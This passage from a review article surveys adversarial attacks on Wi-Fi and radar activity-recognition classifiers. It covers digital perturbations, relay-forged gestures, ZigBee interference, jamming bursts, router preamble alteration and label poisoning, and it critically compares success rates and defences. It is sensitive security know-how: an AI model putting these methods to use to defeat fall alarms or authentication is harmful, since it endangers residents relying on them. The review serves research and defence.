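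Yang and colleagues set a separate limit on the perturbation for each activity and described all the limits as small relative to the range between the highest and lowest readings, which a few extreme readings can stretch. As a share of the readings' standard deviation, which reflects their typical fluctuation, the limit was 36% for "no vital signs", 34% for walking, 15% for turning and 4% for lying. The iterative attack's damage follows the same order, so the differences between activities may be due more to the limits than to the activities themselves.

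The test set was also less varied than its size suggests. Its 19,845 samples came from only 21 recordings of 1,200 readings each. Each sample was a window of 256 consecutive readings, and successive windows in a recording started just one reading apart, so neighbouring samples were almost identical.

The first such test on Wi-Fi CSI came a year later. Ambalkar, Wang and Mao (2021), in *Adversarial Human Activity Recognition Using Wi-Fi CSI*, used a public dataset in which six people performed seven activities, such as falling, sitting down and running, between a router and a laptop three metres apart. Their network processed CSI amplitudes both forwards and backwards in time and learned which moments to weight most heavily. It was about 85% accurate on clean data. White-box one-step, projected and momentum attacks all reduced accuracy to below 30% at the largest perturbation, compared with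 14% for random guessing. The projected and momentum attacks, which are iterative, lowered accuracy more than the one-step attack.

The size of that perturbation is hard to tell because Ambalkar and colleagues set ε to 0.7 but gave no perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), and their formulas use ε in two ways. In the sign method, ε is the size of the change to every entry, but in their formula for projected gradient descent, it limits the overall length of the perturbation. Spread evenly over 45,000 entries, a perturbation of length 0.7 would change each by about 0.003. The experiment shows that the network was vulnerable and that iteration helped the attack, but its perturbation budget cannot be compared with those of later studies.

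### Changing frames in which nobody moves

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding test on radar. The data consisted of 2,347 recordings of nine people performing six gestures, including swipes, drumming and a raised thumb. The networks classified sequences of 50 heatmaps of distance against speed, and were tested on people absent from the training data. Without an attack, their accuracy was only 67% to 74%.

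Every attack was targeted and subject to limits that many digital experiments ignore. Altered values stayed within the range found in real recordings, since radar data always contain some noise, and were rounded to the 256 levels of a greyscale image. The attacker had one second of computing time per sample, enough for about 200 steps of the iterative method on the smaller network.

When the attacker had full access to the model, the iterative method succeeded every time, and its median perturbation changed no cell by more than about one grey level. Carlini-Wagner, generally considered the stronger attack, did slightly worse on the two purely convolutional networks and succeeded 84% of the time on a third network with an LSTM. It needs more computation per step and often hit the time limit before finishing, so which attack is strongest depends partly on how long the attacker has.

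The next experiments limited the attacker's knowledge. Separate models were trained on data from separate groups of people, so the attacker could have the right network design but the wrong data, the right data but the wrong design, or neither.

They also tried an attack that leaves the gesture frames unchanged. A quick swipe fills fewer than 50 frames, so the system pads the recording to 50 with copies of a median frame, computed over the whole dataset to avoid favouring any label. The padding attack alters these copies. At each step, it follows the gradient towards the target label but changes only the three padding frames it has altered least so far. Without that rule, the perturbation was concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably change the label. The table gives success rates against a small convolutional network and one about 12 times larger.

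| What the attacker has | Iterative attack, small network | Iterative attack, large network | Padding attack, small network | Padding attack, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 100% | 100% | 84% | 74% |
| Its design, with other people's data | 79% | 35% | 68% | 51% |
| Its training data, with another design | 35% | 28% | 48% | 28% |
| Another design and other people's data | 30% | 19% | 41% | 25% |

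The network named in each column is the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation. In most of the black-box rows, the padding attack did as well as the ordinary attack or better. With full access, however, the padding perturbations were 4 to 16 times as large overall, and the attacker could prepare them in advance, without the one-second limit. The results therefore don't show that empty frames matter more to the classifier than the gesture does. Long gestures such as drumming and shaking left little or no padding to alter, which limited the padding attack's success rate.

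A further experiment suggests that the gesture matters more to the classifier than the padding. Ozbulak and colleagues replaced one frame at a time with the median frame and recorded how far the correct label's score fell. The frames whose replacement lowered the score most were also those that the Carlini-Wagner attack had altered most. The attack had changed the padding much less than the gesture.

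The padding attack can't be carried out by radio. Software adds the padding after the radar has finished recording, so no reflector or transmitter can change it. If the server adds the padding, tampering with the link between radar and server won't work either, and the attacker needs access to the server's data between padding and classification.

### One perturbation for many movements

The attacks described so far mostly computed a new perturbation for each recording. In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Xie and colleagues (2023) looked for a single perturbation that would push many different recordings towards one chosen label. This is harder than making a universal perturbation that causes any error, because samples from every activity have to receive the same label. Their algorithm builds the perturbation iteratively over a set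 of activity samples.

They attacked two kinds of radar model for fitness tracking. One takes heatmaps, whose cells hold continuous values, so the gradient methods above apply directly. The other takes voxel data. The radar's software reduces the reflections to a cloud of points, divides the space into small boxes called voxels, and counts the points in each.

The number of points in a voxel must be a whole number. If the gradient method produces a change of 0.3 extra points in each of ten voxels, rounding removes the whole perturbation. The attacker has to concentrate the change, for instance by adding one point to each of three voxels. Many voxels are also empty, so the attacker cannot remove points from them. The attacker therefore has to choose which points to add or remove, which is more like replacing words in a text than adjusting pixels.

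In the black-box version, the attacker lacks both the model's weights and enough recordings. To work without the weights, Xie and colleagues used knowledge distillation, which trains a surrogate to reproduce the target model's outputs. To make up for the shortage of recordings, they used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce samples resembling real ones. Distillation requires the target's outputs for a set of inputs, so the attacker must still be able to query the model. An attacker might be able to do this with a fitness app that displays its results, but perhaps not with a sealed alarm.

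The main result is an average success rate above 90%, which is high for a targeted attack. But because this is an average over settings, it doesn't show the success rate for black-box attacks or for attacks on voxels. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the same iterative method ranged from 100% when the attacker had the target model to 13% when the attacker had only the model's design, which in that case was the network with an LSTM.

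### Wi-Fi gestures with less and less knowledge

*Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of attackers on two public datasets. The first, SignFi, contains 276 sign-language signs recorded in a laboratory and a home. The study used six gestures from the second, Widar, performed by three people in a classroom. The classifier was a convolutional network that took the strengths of the CSI as input.

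Every perturbation budget was set as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), so the attacks were compared at equal energy. At −33 dB, where the perturbation is about 2% of the signal's size, the untargeted white-box results on SignFi were 61.4% for the sign method, 89.5% for projected gradient descent with three steps and 91.2% for DeepFool. Random noise of the same power had no effect.

Projected gradient descent already reached 86.3% with a single step. Yin and colleagues credit the method's more careful construction of the perturbation, but a single step involves no iteration, so their version differs from the sign method only in keeping the sizes of the gradients. Most of the improvement therefore came from using limited energy better, as in the example with three CSI strengths.

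Targeted attacks on Widar needed a more careful method. At about −32 dB, with a drawn letter O as the target, the sign method succeeded in 21% of cases and projected gradient descent in 78.8%. The 78.8% figure understates the attack's success because it appears to count recordings of an actual O as failures. Among the other five gestures, 80% to 100% of the recordings were classified as an O.

The black-box attacks used a universal perturbation. The algorithm that builds it starts from zero and goes through the attacker's own recordings. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the surrogate model's prediction for a recording, the algorithm uses DeepFool to compute the smallest addition that would, and adds it to the perturbation. Once the perturbation changes the predicted labels of enough recordings, the algorithm scales it to the permitted energy.

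In the first test, the attacker knew the list of signs and the network design, but had recordings from a different building than the target model's. The two environments differed so much that a model trained on the home recordings recognised 9% of the laboratory ones, and a model trained on the laboratory recordings recognised 7.8% of the home ones. Even so, at −17 dB, a perturbation made from home data succeeded against the laboratory model in 89.0% of cases, and one made from laboratory data succeeded against the home model in 94.8%. When the attacker also had to guess the network design, the success rate averaged 89.4% over 16 pairings. The peak of 95.6% in the paper's summary comes from these black-box tests.

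These rates are close to the white-box ones, but an attacker who knew less needed perturbations with about 40 times the energy. A perturbation at −17 dB has 14% of the signal's amplitude. An attack counted as successful if it produced any wrong answer out of 275.

In the most restricted version, the attacker doesn't know which gestures the system recognises. Widar's recordings come from several receivers at once, and Yin and colleagues treated one receiver as an eavesdropper's, which captures CSI without labels. The attacker groups these recordings by similarity using k-means clustering, then trains a surrogate model to predict each recording's group number, or pseudo-label. A universal perturbation made for this surrogate succeeded in about 80% of cases on average.

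Random noise of equal power succeeded 40% of the time in the same experiment, so the design of the perturbation accounts for about half of the 80%. Even so, 80% is close to the 83% expected from random guessing among six gestures. The eavesdropper also had a considerable advantage, because its receiver was in the same room and recorded the same people making the same gestures.

The number of clusters, from three to nine, made little difference, and the pseudo-labels worked about as well as the true ones. Yin and colleagues explain the transfer of universal perturbations between buildings by the gestures that the two models share, which would lead both to learn common features. But a surrogate that sorts recordings into three arbitrary groups has not learned to distinguish six gestures, and perturbations made with it still worked. This suggests that they exploit something more general, such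 as the way convolutional networks respond to CSI patterns of any kind, although the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### How much two defences recovered

Yin and colleagues then repeated the attacks on defended models. Adversarial training adds attacked samples to the training data, and randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The table gives attack success rates on SignFi at −33 dB, and its last row gives accuracy on clean data.

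| | No defence | Trained on sign-method attacks | Trained on projected-gradient attacks | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method | 61% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 86–90% | 15% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 75% | 46% | 14% |
| Accuracy without attack | about 99% | 93% | 87% | about 99% |

Adversarial training worked well against the gradient attacks used in training and much less well against DeepFool. Smoothing performed more evenly across attacks, did not reduce clean accuracy at the chosen noise level, and took less time to train.

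Both defences cut the success rate of the universal perturbations from the other building to a few per cent or less. That test was lenient, because the attacker computed the perturbations on an undefended surrogate. An attacker who expected a defence could train a defended surrogate instead.

For 70.1% of the test samples, smoothing also guaranteed that no perturbation up to −43 dB would change the model's answer. Perturbations at that limit have a tenth of the energy of those in the white-box comparison, and far less than those in the universal attacks.

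### Why edit the input and not the answer?

All these experiments assume that the attacker can write to the classifier's input. Someone with that much access could often change the output instead, for example from "fall" to "lying down", in which case altering the signal would give them no further advantage.

An attacker can sometimes alter the recorded signal without having access to the classifier or its output. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises the sensor's data acquisition or its wireless link. Ozbulak and colleagues add, as another point of attack, the transfer of frames from the radar to a server in the home. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, list malicious firmware, compromised software and access to stored sensing data. In each case, the classifier and its output may be on another machine that the attacker cannot reach.

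But an attacker on that link could more easily replay a recording. If the attacker replaces the frames of a fall with recorded frames of someone lying in bed, the classifier will label the frames it receives correctly and miss the fall. A small perturbation is worth the trouble only if something else would expose the replay, such as a second program that tracks breathing from the same CSI or a comparison with another receiver's CSI.

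Yin and colleagues' black-box attacker can add to the model's input but cannot read it. This fits a transmitter across the room, which affects the CSI without receiving the values the victim computes, better than it fits an intruder inside the computer. The digital experiment is a stand-in for an attack over the air. Yin and colleagues defend it as the worst case because direct editing avoids interference and the echoes of the room.

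Testing a classifier on altered recordings gives an estimate of its worst-case sensitivity. A successful attack proves that the classifier mislabels some inputs very close to a real recording. Random noise of the same power often does not change the label, so ordinary reliability tests would not reveal this weakness.

Attacks that succeed on recorded signals may fail over the air. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) reports that enforcing physical signal constraints drastically reduces attack success rates, and concludes that tests of unconstrained attacks substantially overstate the danger over the air. Yin and colleagues do not establish how much of a perturbation would survive filtering, normalisation or timing errors.

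DeepFool succeeded against the model trained on sign-method attacks, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A certificate is stronger evidence because it covers every change to the classifier's input up to the stated size, whether the change comes from software or from an antenna.

However, "worst case" applies only to perturbations of a given size. Researchers who alter recordings digitally keep perturbations tiny so that the altered recording looks unchanged, but an attacker transmitting in a room doesn't need to keep them that small. Yin and colleagues' certificate covers perturbations only up to −43 dB, or 0.7% of the signal's size. Kim and colleagues' router could add a far larger perturbation while still delivering nearly all its packets.

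## Experiments that send the disturbance over the air

Since 2021, several groups have tried to fool Wi-Fi sensing over the air while people moved around in real rooms. Some used a separate transmitter, whose signal has to compete with the router's. Others controlled the router and altered the packets from which the victim computes its channel state information (CSI). The WiIntruder attack in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* also uses a separate transmitter, and its tests cover user authentication and breathing monitors.

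### A relay that imitates a moving hand

Zhou and colleagues used their phase-rotating relay to attack Widar3.0, a gesture recognition system with public code and data. Widar3.0 places one transmitter and six receivers around the user. It uses the Doppler shifts at the receivers to estimate how much of the reflected energy comes from body parts moving at each velocity, and a convolutional network classifies this estimate as one of six gestures, such as clapping, sliding or drawing a circle. The rebuilt system recognised 99.4% of gestures when it was not under attack.

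The attacker wants the system to mistake one particular gesture for another, and six gestures give 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the attacker queries a copy of the system in advance to find a pattern of Doppler shifts that works. The simpler search tries one constant shift for the whole gesture. It needed at most 20 queries and found a working pattern for 19 pairs. The other search divides the gesture into a few time slots and chooses a shift for each. It needed about 53 queries on average and found patterns for 28 pairs. In both pairs where it failed, the original gesture was clapping, which takes about one second, while the other gestures take about 1.7 seconds.

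Fifteen volunteers then performed the gestures in two living rooms and a meeting room while the attacker transmitted these patterns. The constant patterns succeeded in 73.64% of trials and the divided ones in 70.35%, but these averages leave out the pairs for which the search had found no pattern. If those pairs count as failures and all pairs are weighted equally, the divided patterns do better, with about 66% against 47% for the constant ones. On the 19 pairs that both methods covered, the divided patterns succeeded 79.15% of the time, which implies about 52% on the nine harder pairs that only they covered.

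The relay also worked when nobody was making a gesture. In more than 150 such attempts, the constant patterns succeeded 77.2% of the time and the divided ones 75.0%. These attacks are closer to forgery than to a usual adversarial example, because there is no real gesture to alter. Even with a person present, the attack depends on overpowering the real movement, and success fell sharply when the relay's power dropped from a tenth of the transmitter's to a hundredth.

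The forged gestures did not have to be realistic. Widar3.0 classified one as "pushing and pulling" although it corresponded to an object that moved away for half a second and then stood still. The patterns that produced "sliding" were almost the same whatever the person was doing. The classifier evidently relies on a few features of each gesture, which an attacker can supply without reproducing the whole movement.

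The experiment left out an important difficulty that a real attacker would face. A real relay must receive and transmit on the same frequency at the same time, and cancel its own transmission from what it receives. Zhou and colleagues had no such device, so they connected the attacker's radio to the victim's transmitter by cable and sent a slightly delayed copy of the signal. To check the substitution, they simulated the echoes that a real relay would pick up and found the intended Doppler pattern at all six receivers. The simulation accounts for echoes, but a real relay would still have to cancel its own transmission well enough to forward a clean copy.

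They did not measure packet loss. Li and colleagues object that attacks of this kind corrupt the data in the packets, but a relay probably does not, because it forwards both the preamble and the data. The receiver should therefore treat the forged reflection as another echo and correct for it.

### Interference from a ZigBee device

ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for smart-home sensors and switches, shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used this overlap for an untargeted attack in *IS-WARS* (2021). A Wi-Fi receiver cannot decode a ZigBee signal. If one arrives during the preamble, the CSI includes its energy as if the room had caused it.

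Because the ZigBee signal has no fixed relation to the Wi-Fi preamble, the attacker can only choose how strong the interference is, which frequencies it covers and where it comes from. Weak interference has little effect, while strong interference makes the Wi-Fi transmitter wait for a clear channel or the receiver discard the packet. To find a level in between, the attacker monitors the CSI, makes small changes to the settings and keeps those that improve a score. The score rises when the features used for recognition change more and falls when the channel estimate would make decoding unreliable.

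This is closer to well-tuned noise than to a perturbation computed from a classifier's gradient. In the experiments, the attacker knows only the frequency band and the CSI it overhears, but Kim and colleagues list the attack as requiring the classifier and the length, duration and sampling rate of its input. This may be because the score includes a threshold for how far the features must move before the classifier errs, which an attacker without the classifier has to guess.

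The attacked network had convolutional and LSTM layers, and its CSI came from two phones 1.5 metres apart in a 3-by-5-metre room. Ten volunteers performed five activities. The attack reduced accuracy from about 93% to 53%. Random guessing among five activities would give 20%, although Huang and colleagues describe the 53% as close to random guessing. Resting was among the easiest activities to disguise, with 61% of samples misclassified, because the interference made it look as though somebody was moving. Activities with larger movements were somewhat harder to hide, so the attack is better at creating false movement than at concealing real movement.

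A useful control replaced the attacker with an ordinary ZigBee device.

| ZigBee devices present | Wi-Fi packets delivered | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.63% | 93% |
| One ordinary device | 49.11% | 76% |
| One attacking device | 84.10% | 53% |
| Both | 47.42% | 59% |

The ordinary device destroyed far more packets but did less harm to recognition. Huang and colleagues explain that packets received despite strong interference are mostly those it hardly affected, so their CSI is fairly clean, while the attacker's milder interference lets distorted packets through. But the two devices differed in frequency, power and position, so the comparison does not show which of the three mattered most.

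A more advanced version moved the ZigBee device at 2 centimetres per second to add a Doppler shift. The distorted signals then resembled those of other activities more closely. But at 2.4 GHz this speed produces a shift of only 0.16 Hz, compared with tens of hertz for a moving hand, so the improvement may come from the device's change of position instead.

### Silencing the router at chosen moments

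In *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2022) delete parts of the CSI without altering the rest. A Wi-Fi device listens before it transmits and waits if the channel is busy. A burst of Wi-Fi traffic from the attacker therefore makes the victim's transmitter hold back its packets, so the receiver gets no CSI until the burst ends.

At 100 packets per second, a two-second activity should give 200 rows of CSI, and five 40-millisecond bursts would remove 20 of them. Recognition systems often fill such gaps by interpolation, which draws a smooth line between the packets on either side. If the length of a reflected path changes at 1.5 m/s, a 40-millisecond gap hides a whole cycle of the CSI at 5 GHz.

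The untargeted attack sends bursts at random times and requires no knowledge of the classifier. The targeted attack needs a suitable schedule of bursts, which a gradient cannot find because each packet is either present or missing. Liu and colleagues therefore encode each schedule as a string of bits and use a genetic algorithm, which copies the most successful strings, recombines them and flips some bits at random. They score each schedule on several recordings of the same activity and at several delays, so that it still works if the attacker starts late or the person moves a little differently.

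For the targeted attack, the attacker must notice when an activity begins and know the classifier's design and how it extracts features, but doesn't need its weights. Liu and colleagues call this "grey-box". In tests on four recognition systems with 17 volunteers, the untargeted attack succeeded about 80% of the time and the targeted attack up to 60%. The longer journal version, *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024), reports that the attacks still work without a line of sight and in a black-box setting. But to get the best targeted results, the attacker must recreate the victim's surroundings and device placement.

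Liu and colleagues argue that their attack is stealthy because normal recordings also contain gaps. Over half of their more than 2,000 normal recordings had gaps, which occur when bodies block the signal, other devices use the channel or hardware drops packets. They limit the number and length of their bursts to the range found in these recordings. These limits are generous, because bursts of the maximum number and length would silence the transmitter for 64% of every second. A program that checked the total amount of missing CSI might notice an attack that passes separate tests of burst number and length.

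The bursts also make the transmitter delay ordinary data, so Kim and colleagues describe the method as denial of service. It has a practical advantage over the relay and the ZigBee attack because the attacker only has to make the victim's transmitter wait, not shape a signal at the receiver.

### One fixed alteration in the router's packets

The attack by Li and colleagues alters the router's preambles. For each target label, an optimisation computes a factor by which to multiply each subcarrier, and the router applies the same factors to every packet. The factors must work whatever the person is doing, so the optimisation uses recordings of all the activities. It also adds CSI collected in the empty rooms at different times of day, to make the factors less sensitive to noise and small changes in the surroundings.

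Thirty-five volunteers took part, 15 in an apartment, 15 in an office and five on a balcony, with the transmitter and receiver two metres apart. One network classified six activities, including kicking, sitting and walking, with 96.57% accuracy. Another identified the person from the same movements with 94.85% accuracy.

The targeted, white-box attack succeeded over the air in 90.47% of cases against activity recognition and 83.83% against user authentication. Without the attack, the networks produced the target label by mistake in only 0.58% and 1.02% of cases, respectively. When Li and colleagues applied the multiplicative factors to recorded CSI, the targeted attack on activity recognition succeeded nearly every time. Noise, hardware and changes in the room therefore lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points. Restricting the attack to multiplication did not contribute to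 this drop, because the digital version had the same restriction.

The choice of algorithm mattered more. In a smaller test with five volunteers in the apartment, the Carlini-Wagner method reached 93.45%, compared with 64.08% for the one-step gradient method.

The black-box results are much weaker. In each case the attacker computed the factors on a surrogate with three convolutional layers.

| What differed in the target model | Targeted success |
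|---|---|
| Trained on other people's data | 65.98% |
| Two convolutional layers | 49.05% |
| An LSTM | 27.17% |
| A transformer | 20.01% |

Random guessing among the six activities would return the target label 17% of the time, so the attack on the transformer achieved almost nothing. An attack computed on the transformer itself succeeded 86.81% of the time, so transformers are still vulnerable. Li and colleagues compare the black-box figures with a white-box rate of 98%, which is closer to the rate in their digital tests than in their physical ones. If the black-box tests were also digital, success in a room could be even lower.

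White-box access is plausible if the victim uses a published model unchanged, which Li and colleagues expect of many systems. Control of the preamble is a bigger assumption. Li and colleagues suppose that an attacker installs altered firmware on the router, but their experiments used software-defined radios. Kim and colleagues write that ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software change the preamble, and that even open-source router firmware does not expose this function. An attacker might therefore need to compromise the chip's own software, which is harder than replacing the router's firmware.

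The size of the transmitted alterations is also uncertain. The limit of 0.05 on their overall size would allow a change of at most 36% on any one subcarrier, but the algorithm separately limits the factors to between 0.5 and 3, and a factor of 3 is a change of 200%. The published algorithm applies the 0.05 limit at each update, measured from CSI that already includes the current factors, so the accumulated change could exceed that limit.

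### Perturbations computed while the person moves

A fixed alteration cannot respond to what the person is doing. At a signal-processing conference in 2025, Kim, Panchagatti and Gerstoft presented a real-time attack that used the fast gradient method to alter preambles. In a later paper with two colleagues, they group it with attacks that have unrealistic requirements, such as knowing the target's architecture or synchronising exactly with its input. Their new system, GRAW, is meant to remove those requirements.

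Kim and colleagues use two networks because the gradient method needs the complete recording of an activity, but the router must transmit before the recording is complete. The first network is a surrogate classifier, an LSTM that processes the CSI both forwards and backwards. They train it on labelled recordings and use its gradients to compute a perturbation for each complete recording. These perturbations serve as training examples for the second network, the generator. It produces the perturbation for the next moment from only the five most recent CSI measurements, which cover about a tenth of a second.

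GRAW trains the generator with generative adversarial imitation learning rather than behavioural cloning, which would make it copy the examples step by step. A network trained by behavioural cloning often does badly when the CSI differs from its training data, as it does in a new room. In GRAW, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the pairs of CSI and perturbation in the examples from the generator's own pairs. Training then changes the generator until the discriminator can no longer separate them well. The generator thus learns how perturbations and CSI go together across whole sequences.

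In one test, Kim and colleagues trained the system where walls or objects blocked the direct path, then used it where the path was clear. GRAW cut the classifier's accuracy by 75% at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −3 dB. Behavioural cloning needed a PSR of +3 dB for the same result, which is about four times the energy if the decibels follow the usual convention for amplitudes.

The generator has no information about which moments will matter most, so it spreads its perturbation fairly evenly over the activity. This makes the attack depend less on where the classifier's input begins and ends.

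Most of the evaluation used CSI recorded from 42 people in five environments, at both 2.4 and 5 GHz. It covered seven classifiers, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a random forest. GRAW was the only remote method that reduced all seven to the level of guessing. On the 5 GHz dataset, it needed 2 dB less perturbation than the next-best method to halve accuracy and 11 dB less to cut it by 80%. Kim and colleagues had to adapt one competing method, by Li and colleagues, to activities of varying length and to several antennas, so the comparison was made under conditions that method was not designed for.

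The classifiers' answers were not random even when accuracy fell to the level of guessing. At −3 dB, one LSTM's recognition of falls dropped almost to zero, while its recognition of running dropped much less. On Kim and colleagues' own dataset, the classifier labelled most perturbed samples as "turn". Average accuracy alone therefore does not show which activities a classifier can still recognise.

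The real-time test used two software-defined radios with two antennas each, in one room. The computation took 0.6 milliseconds, within the 20 milliseconds between updates. At −4 dB, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time and 99.7% of packets arrived intact. At −3 dB, 96.3% of packets arrived. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing only at −2 dB. Kim and colleagues report that the link can stay reliable up to +2 dB if the antennas work together to strengthen one signal. This gives up the extra speed of sending separate data streams, the method used in the −4 dB test.

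At low PSR, the attack worked slightly better over the air than in the corresponding offline calculation. Kim and colleagues attribute the small differences to hardware effects, such as imperfect conversion to an analogue signal, which the offline calculation leaves out.

### What −4 dB and 50% success mean

Kim and colleagues do not state how they convert their average ratio of amplitudes to decibels. The perturbation at −4 dB has 63% of the preamble's amplitude under the usual formula, 20 log₁₀, or 40% under 10 log₁₀, the formula for energies. Both are large compared with the perturbations of about 2% of the signal's size that were enough for success rates near 90% in Yin and colleagues' white-box tests on recorded gestures.

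Success also has an unusual definition here. It is the relative fall in accuracy,

ASR = (A₀ − A)/A₀,

where A₀ is the accuracy without the attack and A the accuracy with it. If a classifier starts at 93%, a success rate of 50% leaves it at 46.5%. Guessing among the five activities in the over-the-air test would give 20%, which corresponds to a success rate of 78%. At −4 dB, the classifier was therefore still well above guessing.

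Huang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy from 93% to 53%, but its success rate depends on how success is defined. Kim and colleagues' formula gives 43%. The formula Li and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, which subtracts the accuracy under attack from the original accuracy, gives 40%. Counting every wrong answer as a success gives 47%.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge of the classifier | Reported success | Packets delivered |
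|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, relay | A chosen gesture | Confidence values from a copy | 70–74%, where the search found a pattern | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues, ZigBee | Any error | None | Accuracy from 93% to 53% | 87.6% before, 84.1% during |
| Liu and colleagues, random bursts | Any error | None | About 80% | Transmitter must wait during bursts |
| Liu and colleagues, planned bursts | A chosen activity | Design and feature extraction | Up to 60% | Transmitter must wait during bursts |
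| Li and colleagues, preamble | A chosen activity or person | Complete | 90% for activities, 84% for people | 85.8% before, 83.8% during |
| Kim and colleagues, preamble | Any error | Only the activities it recognises | Over 50% at −4 dB | 99.7% during |

The 60% for planned bursts is in some ways more impressive than the 80% for random ones, because a classifier that is only guessing is usually wrong but seldom gives the attacker's chosen answer. Li and colleagues' 90% is the highest targeted success rate, and their attacker had the most knowledge. Their method's success rate fell below 30% against a different kind of network.

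### What each study was first to do

Several of these papers claim to be the first of their kind. Huang and colleagues published the earliest attack in the table, an untargeted radio attack on Wi-Fi activity recognition, in September 2021. They claim the first quantitative analysis of how wireless interference affects such systems. In 2022, Liu and colleagues claimed to be the first to carry out both untargeted and targeted attacks physically. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge the ZigBee attack as an earlier untargeted one.

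Zhou and colleagues, also in 2022, write that earlier attacks on wireless signals could not forge gestures. They synthesised a chosen movement and got a gesture system to accept it, even in an empty room.

Li and colleagues' claim to the first physical attack on Wi-Fi sensing systems that use deep learning is too broad, since their own review of related work covers both 2022 attacks. Xiao, Huang and colleagues had also altered preambles in 2023 to attack a system that locates devices. Li and colleagues added a single alteration of the preamble that steers activity recognition or user authentication towards a chosen answer, with little extra packet loss. Kim and colleagues claim the first use of generative adversarial imitation learning for remote attacks on Wi-Fi activity recognition, a narrower claim that is easier to accept.

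### The same technique in the resident's own router

In GRAW, the household's own router uses its control of the preamble to protect residents from unwanted sensing, such as a spy monitoring their daily life. A hostile attacker who controlled the preamble could use the same method to hide a fall from a carer.

PhyCloak, a 2016 system, used a relay to disguise people's movements from unwanted sensors. Zhou and colleagues cite it as the state of the art for the kind of relay their attack needs.

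Protecting a resident's privacy is harder than carrying out a single attack, because the disturbance has to work for every activity, every day, whereas a burglar may need only one false gesture. A success rate of 50% is weak by that standard, and an observer who can still recognise running learns something even when other activities are hidden. The observer may also record the altered CSI and train a new classifier on it.

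The router cannot detect spying, because a device can analyse CSI without sending anything that reveals this. Kim and colleagues therefore expect residents to switch GRAW on when they want it and to share the timing of their activities with the system. They advise against running it all the time, because perturbations strong enough for high success rates noticeably degrade the link.

The altered preamble also reaches devices the residents want to keep working. If a fall alarm uses the same packets, GRAW may hide falls from it too. Kim and colleagues leave this problem to future work. An earlier relay with a directional antenna was meant to disturb only the area where a spy might be, but according to Huang and colleagues, the legitimate sensor's accuracy still dropped from 90% to 78%.

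GRAW changes only the packets of the router it runs on, so a spy who uses a neighbour's router, a separate transmitter or a radar receives unaltered signals. Manufacturers would also have to add support for it to the chips in ordinary routers. Kim and colleagues want the function built into the router's trusted hardware and closed to other software, so that an intruder could not use it against the household.

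## Experiments with falsified training labels

An attacker who can falsify training labels needs no transmitter and no access to the room where the system will run. The attack changes only the labels and leaves the recordings intact. Few researchers have tried this on RF sensing. Of the nine attacks on RF activity recognition in Han and colleagues' 2025 survey, only the one by Singha and colleagues changes labels.

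### Why radio data invite the attack

Recording and labeling data is slow and expensive, so operators have reason to let outsiders do it. *mmWave Radar-Based Unsupervised Gesture Recognition via Image-Aligned Heterogeneous Domain Transfer* (Feng, Cheng and Duan, 2026) gives the substantial cost of annotation as the drawback of conventional radar gesture recognition. Singha and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be an extortionist, someone hired by a competitor, or someone who does it for fun.

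A false label is harder to spot on a heatmap than on a photograph. A push and a pull cover the same distances in opposite order, so a single frame may look the same in both. An operator who filmed the sessions could check the labels against the video, but one who bought the recordings may have nothing to compare them with.

A program could detect swapped push and pull labels better than a person could. The hand moves closer to the radar during a push and farther away during a pull, so a simple rule based on distance could flag many of the mislabelled recordings. The rule would fail if a recording also included the hand's return to its starting position. Singha and colleagues did not test such a check.

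### Six gestures and three ways to mislabel them

Singha and colleagues recorded 25 volunteers in six rooms, collecting 1,775 recordings of each gesture. The volunteers stood or sat 0.6 to 1 metre from the radar, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side. The researchers trained the networks on 6,300 recordings from a bedroom, a laboratory and two offices, validated them on 2,100 from a meeting room, and tested them on 2,250 from a living room. Because the data were split by room, not by person, the same volunteers could appear in both the training and test data.

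The six gestures form three pairs in which the hand follows the same path in opposite directions: push and pull, slide left and slide right, and the two circular turns. A random attack gives randomly chosen recordings any of the five wrong labels. An across-trajectory attack picks a few gestures and gives their recordings the label of a gesture with a different path, for example changing "push" to "slide left". An inner-trajectory attack changes a label to the other one in its pair, for example "push" to "pull", which may help to conceal the tampering.

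The across- and inner-trajectory attacks each have two forms. In the asymmetric form, the attacker relabels some pushes as "pull" and leaves the pulls' labels unchanged. In the symmetric form, the attacker also relabels an equal number of pulls as "push". In research on image labels, "symmetric" instead means that labels are replaced uniformly at random, which is close to Singha and colleagues' random attack.

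### How false labels corrupt pairs

Singha and colleagues compared ordinary training with supervised contrastive learning. Ordinary training adjusts the network according to its error on each recording. In supervised contrastive learning, the network turns each recording i into an embedding, zᵢ, which is a list of 128 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of two recordings closer together if they have the same label (a positive pair) and further apart if they have different labels (a negative pair). The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features.

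The loss for recording i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log[exp(zᵢ·zₚ/θ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/θ)],

where p runs over P(i), the other recordings in the batch with the same label, and a runs over all the other recordings. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two embeddings are, and θ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

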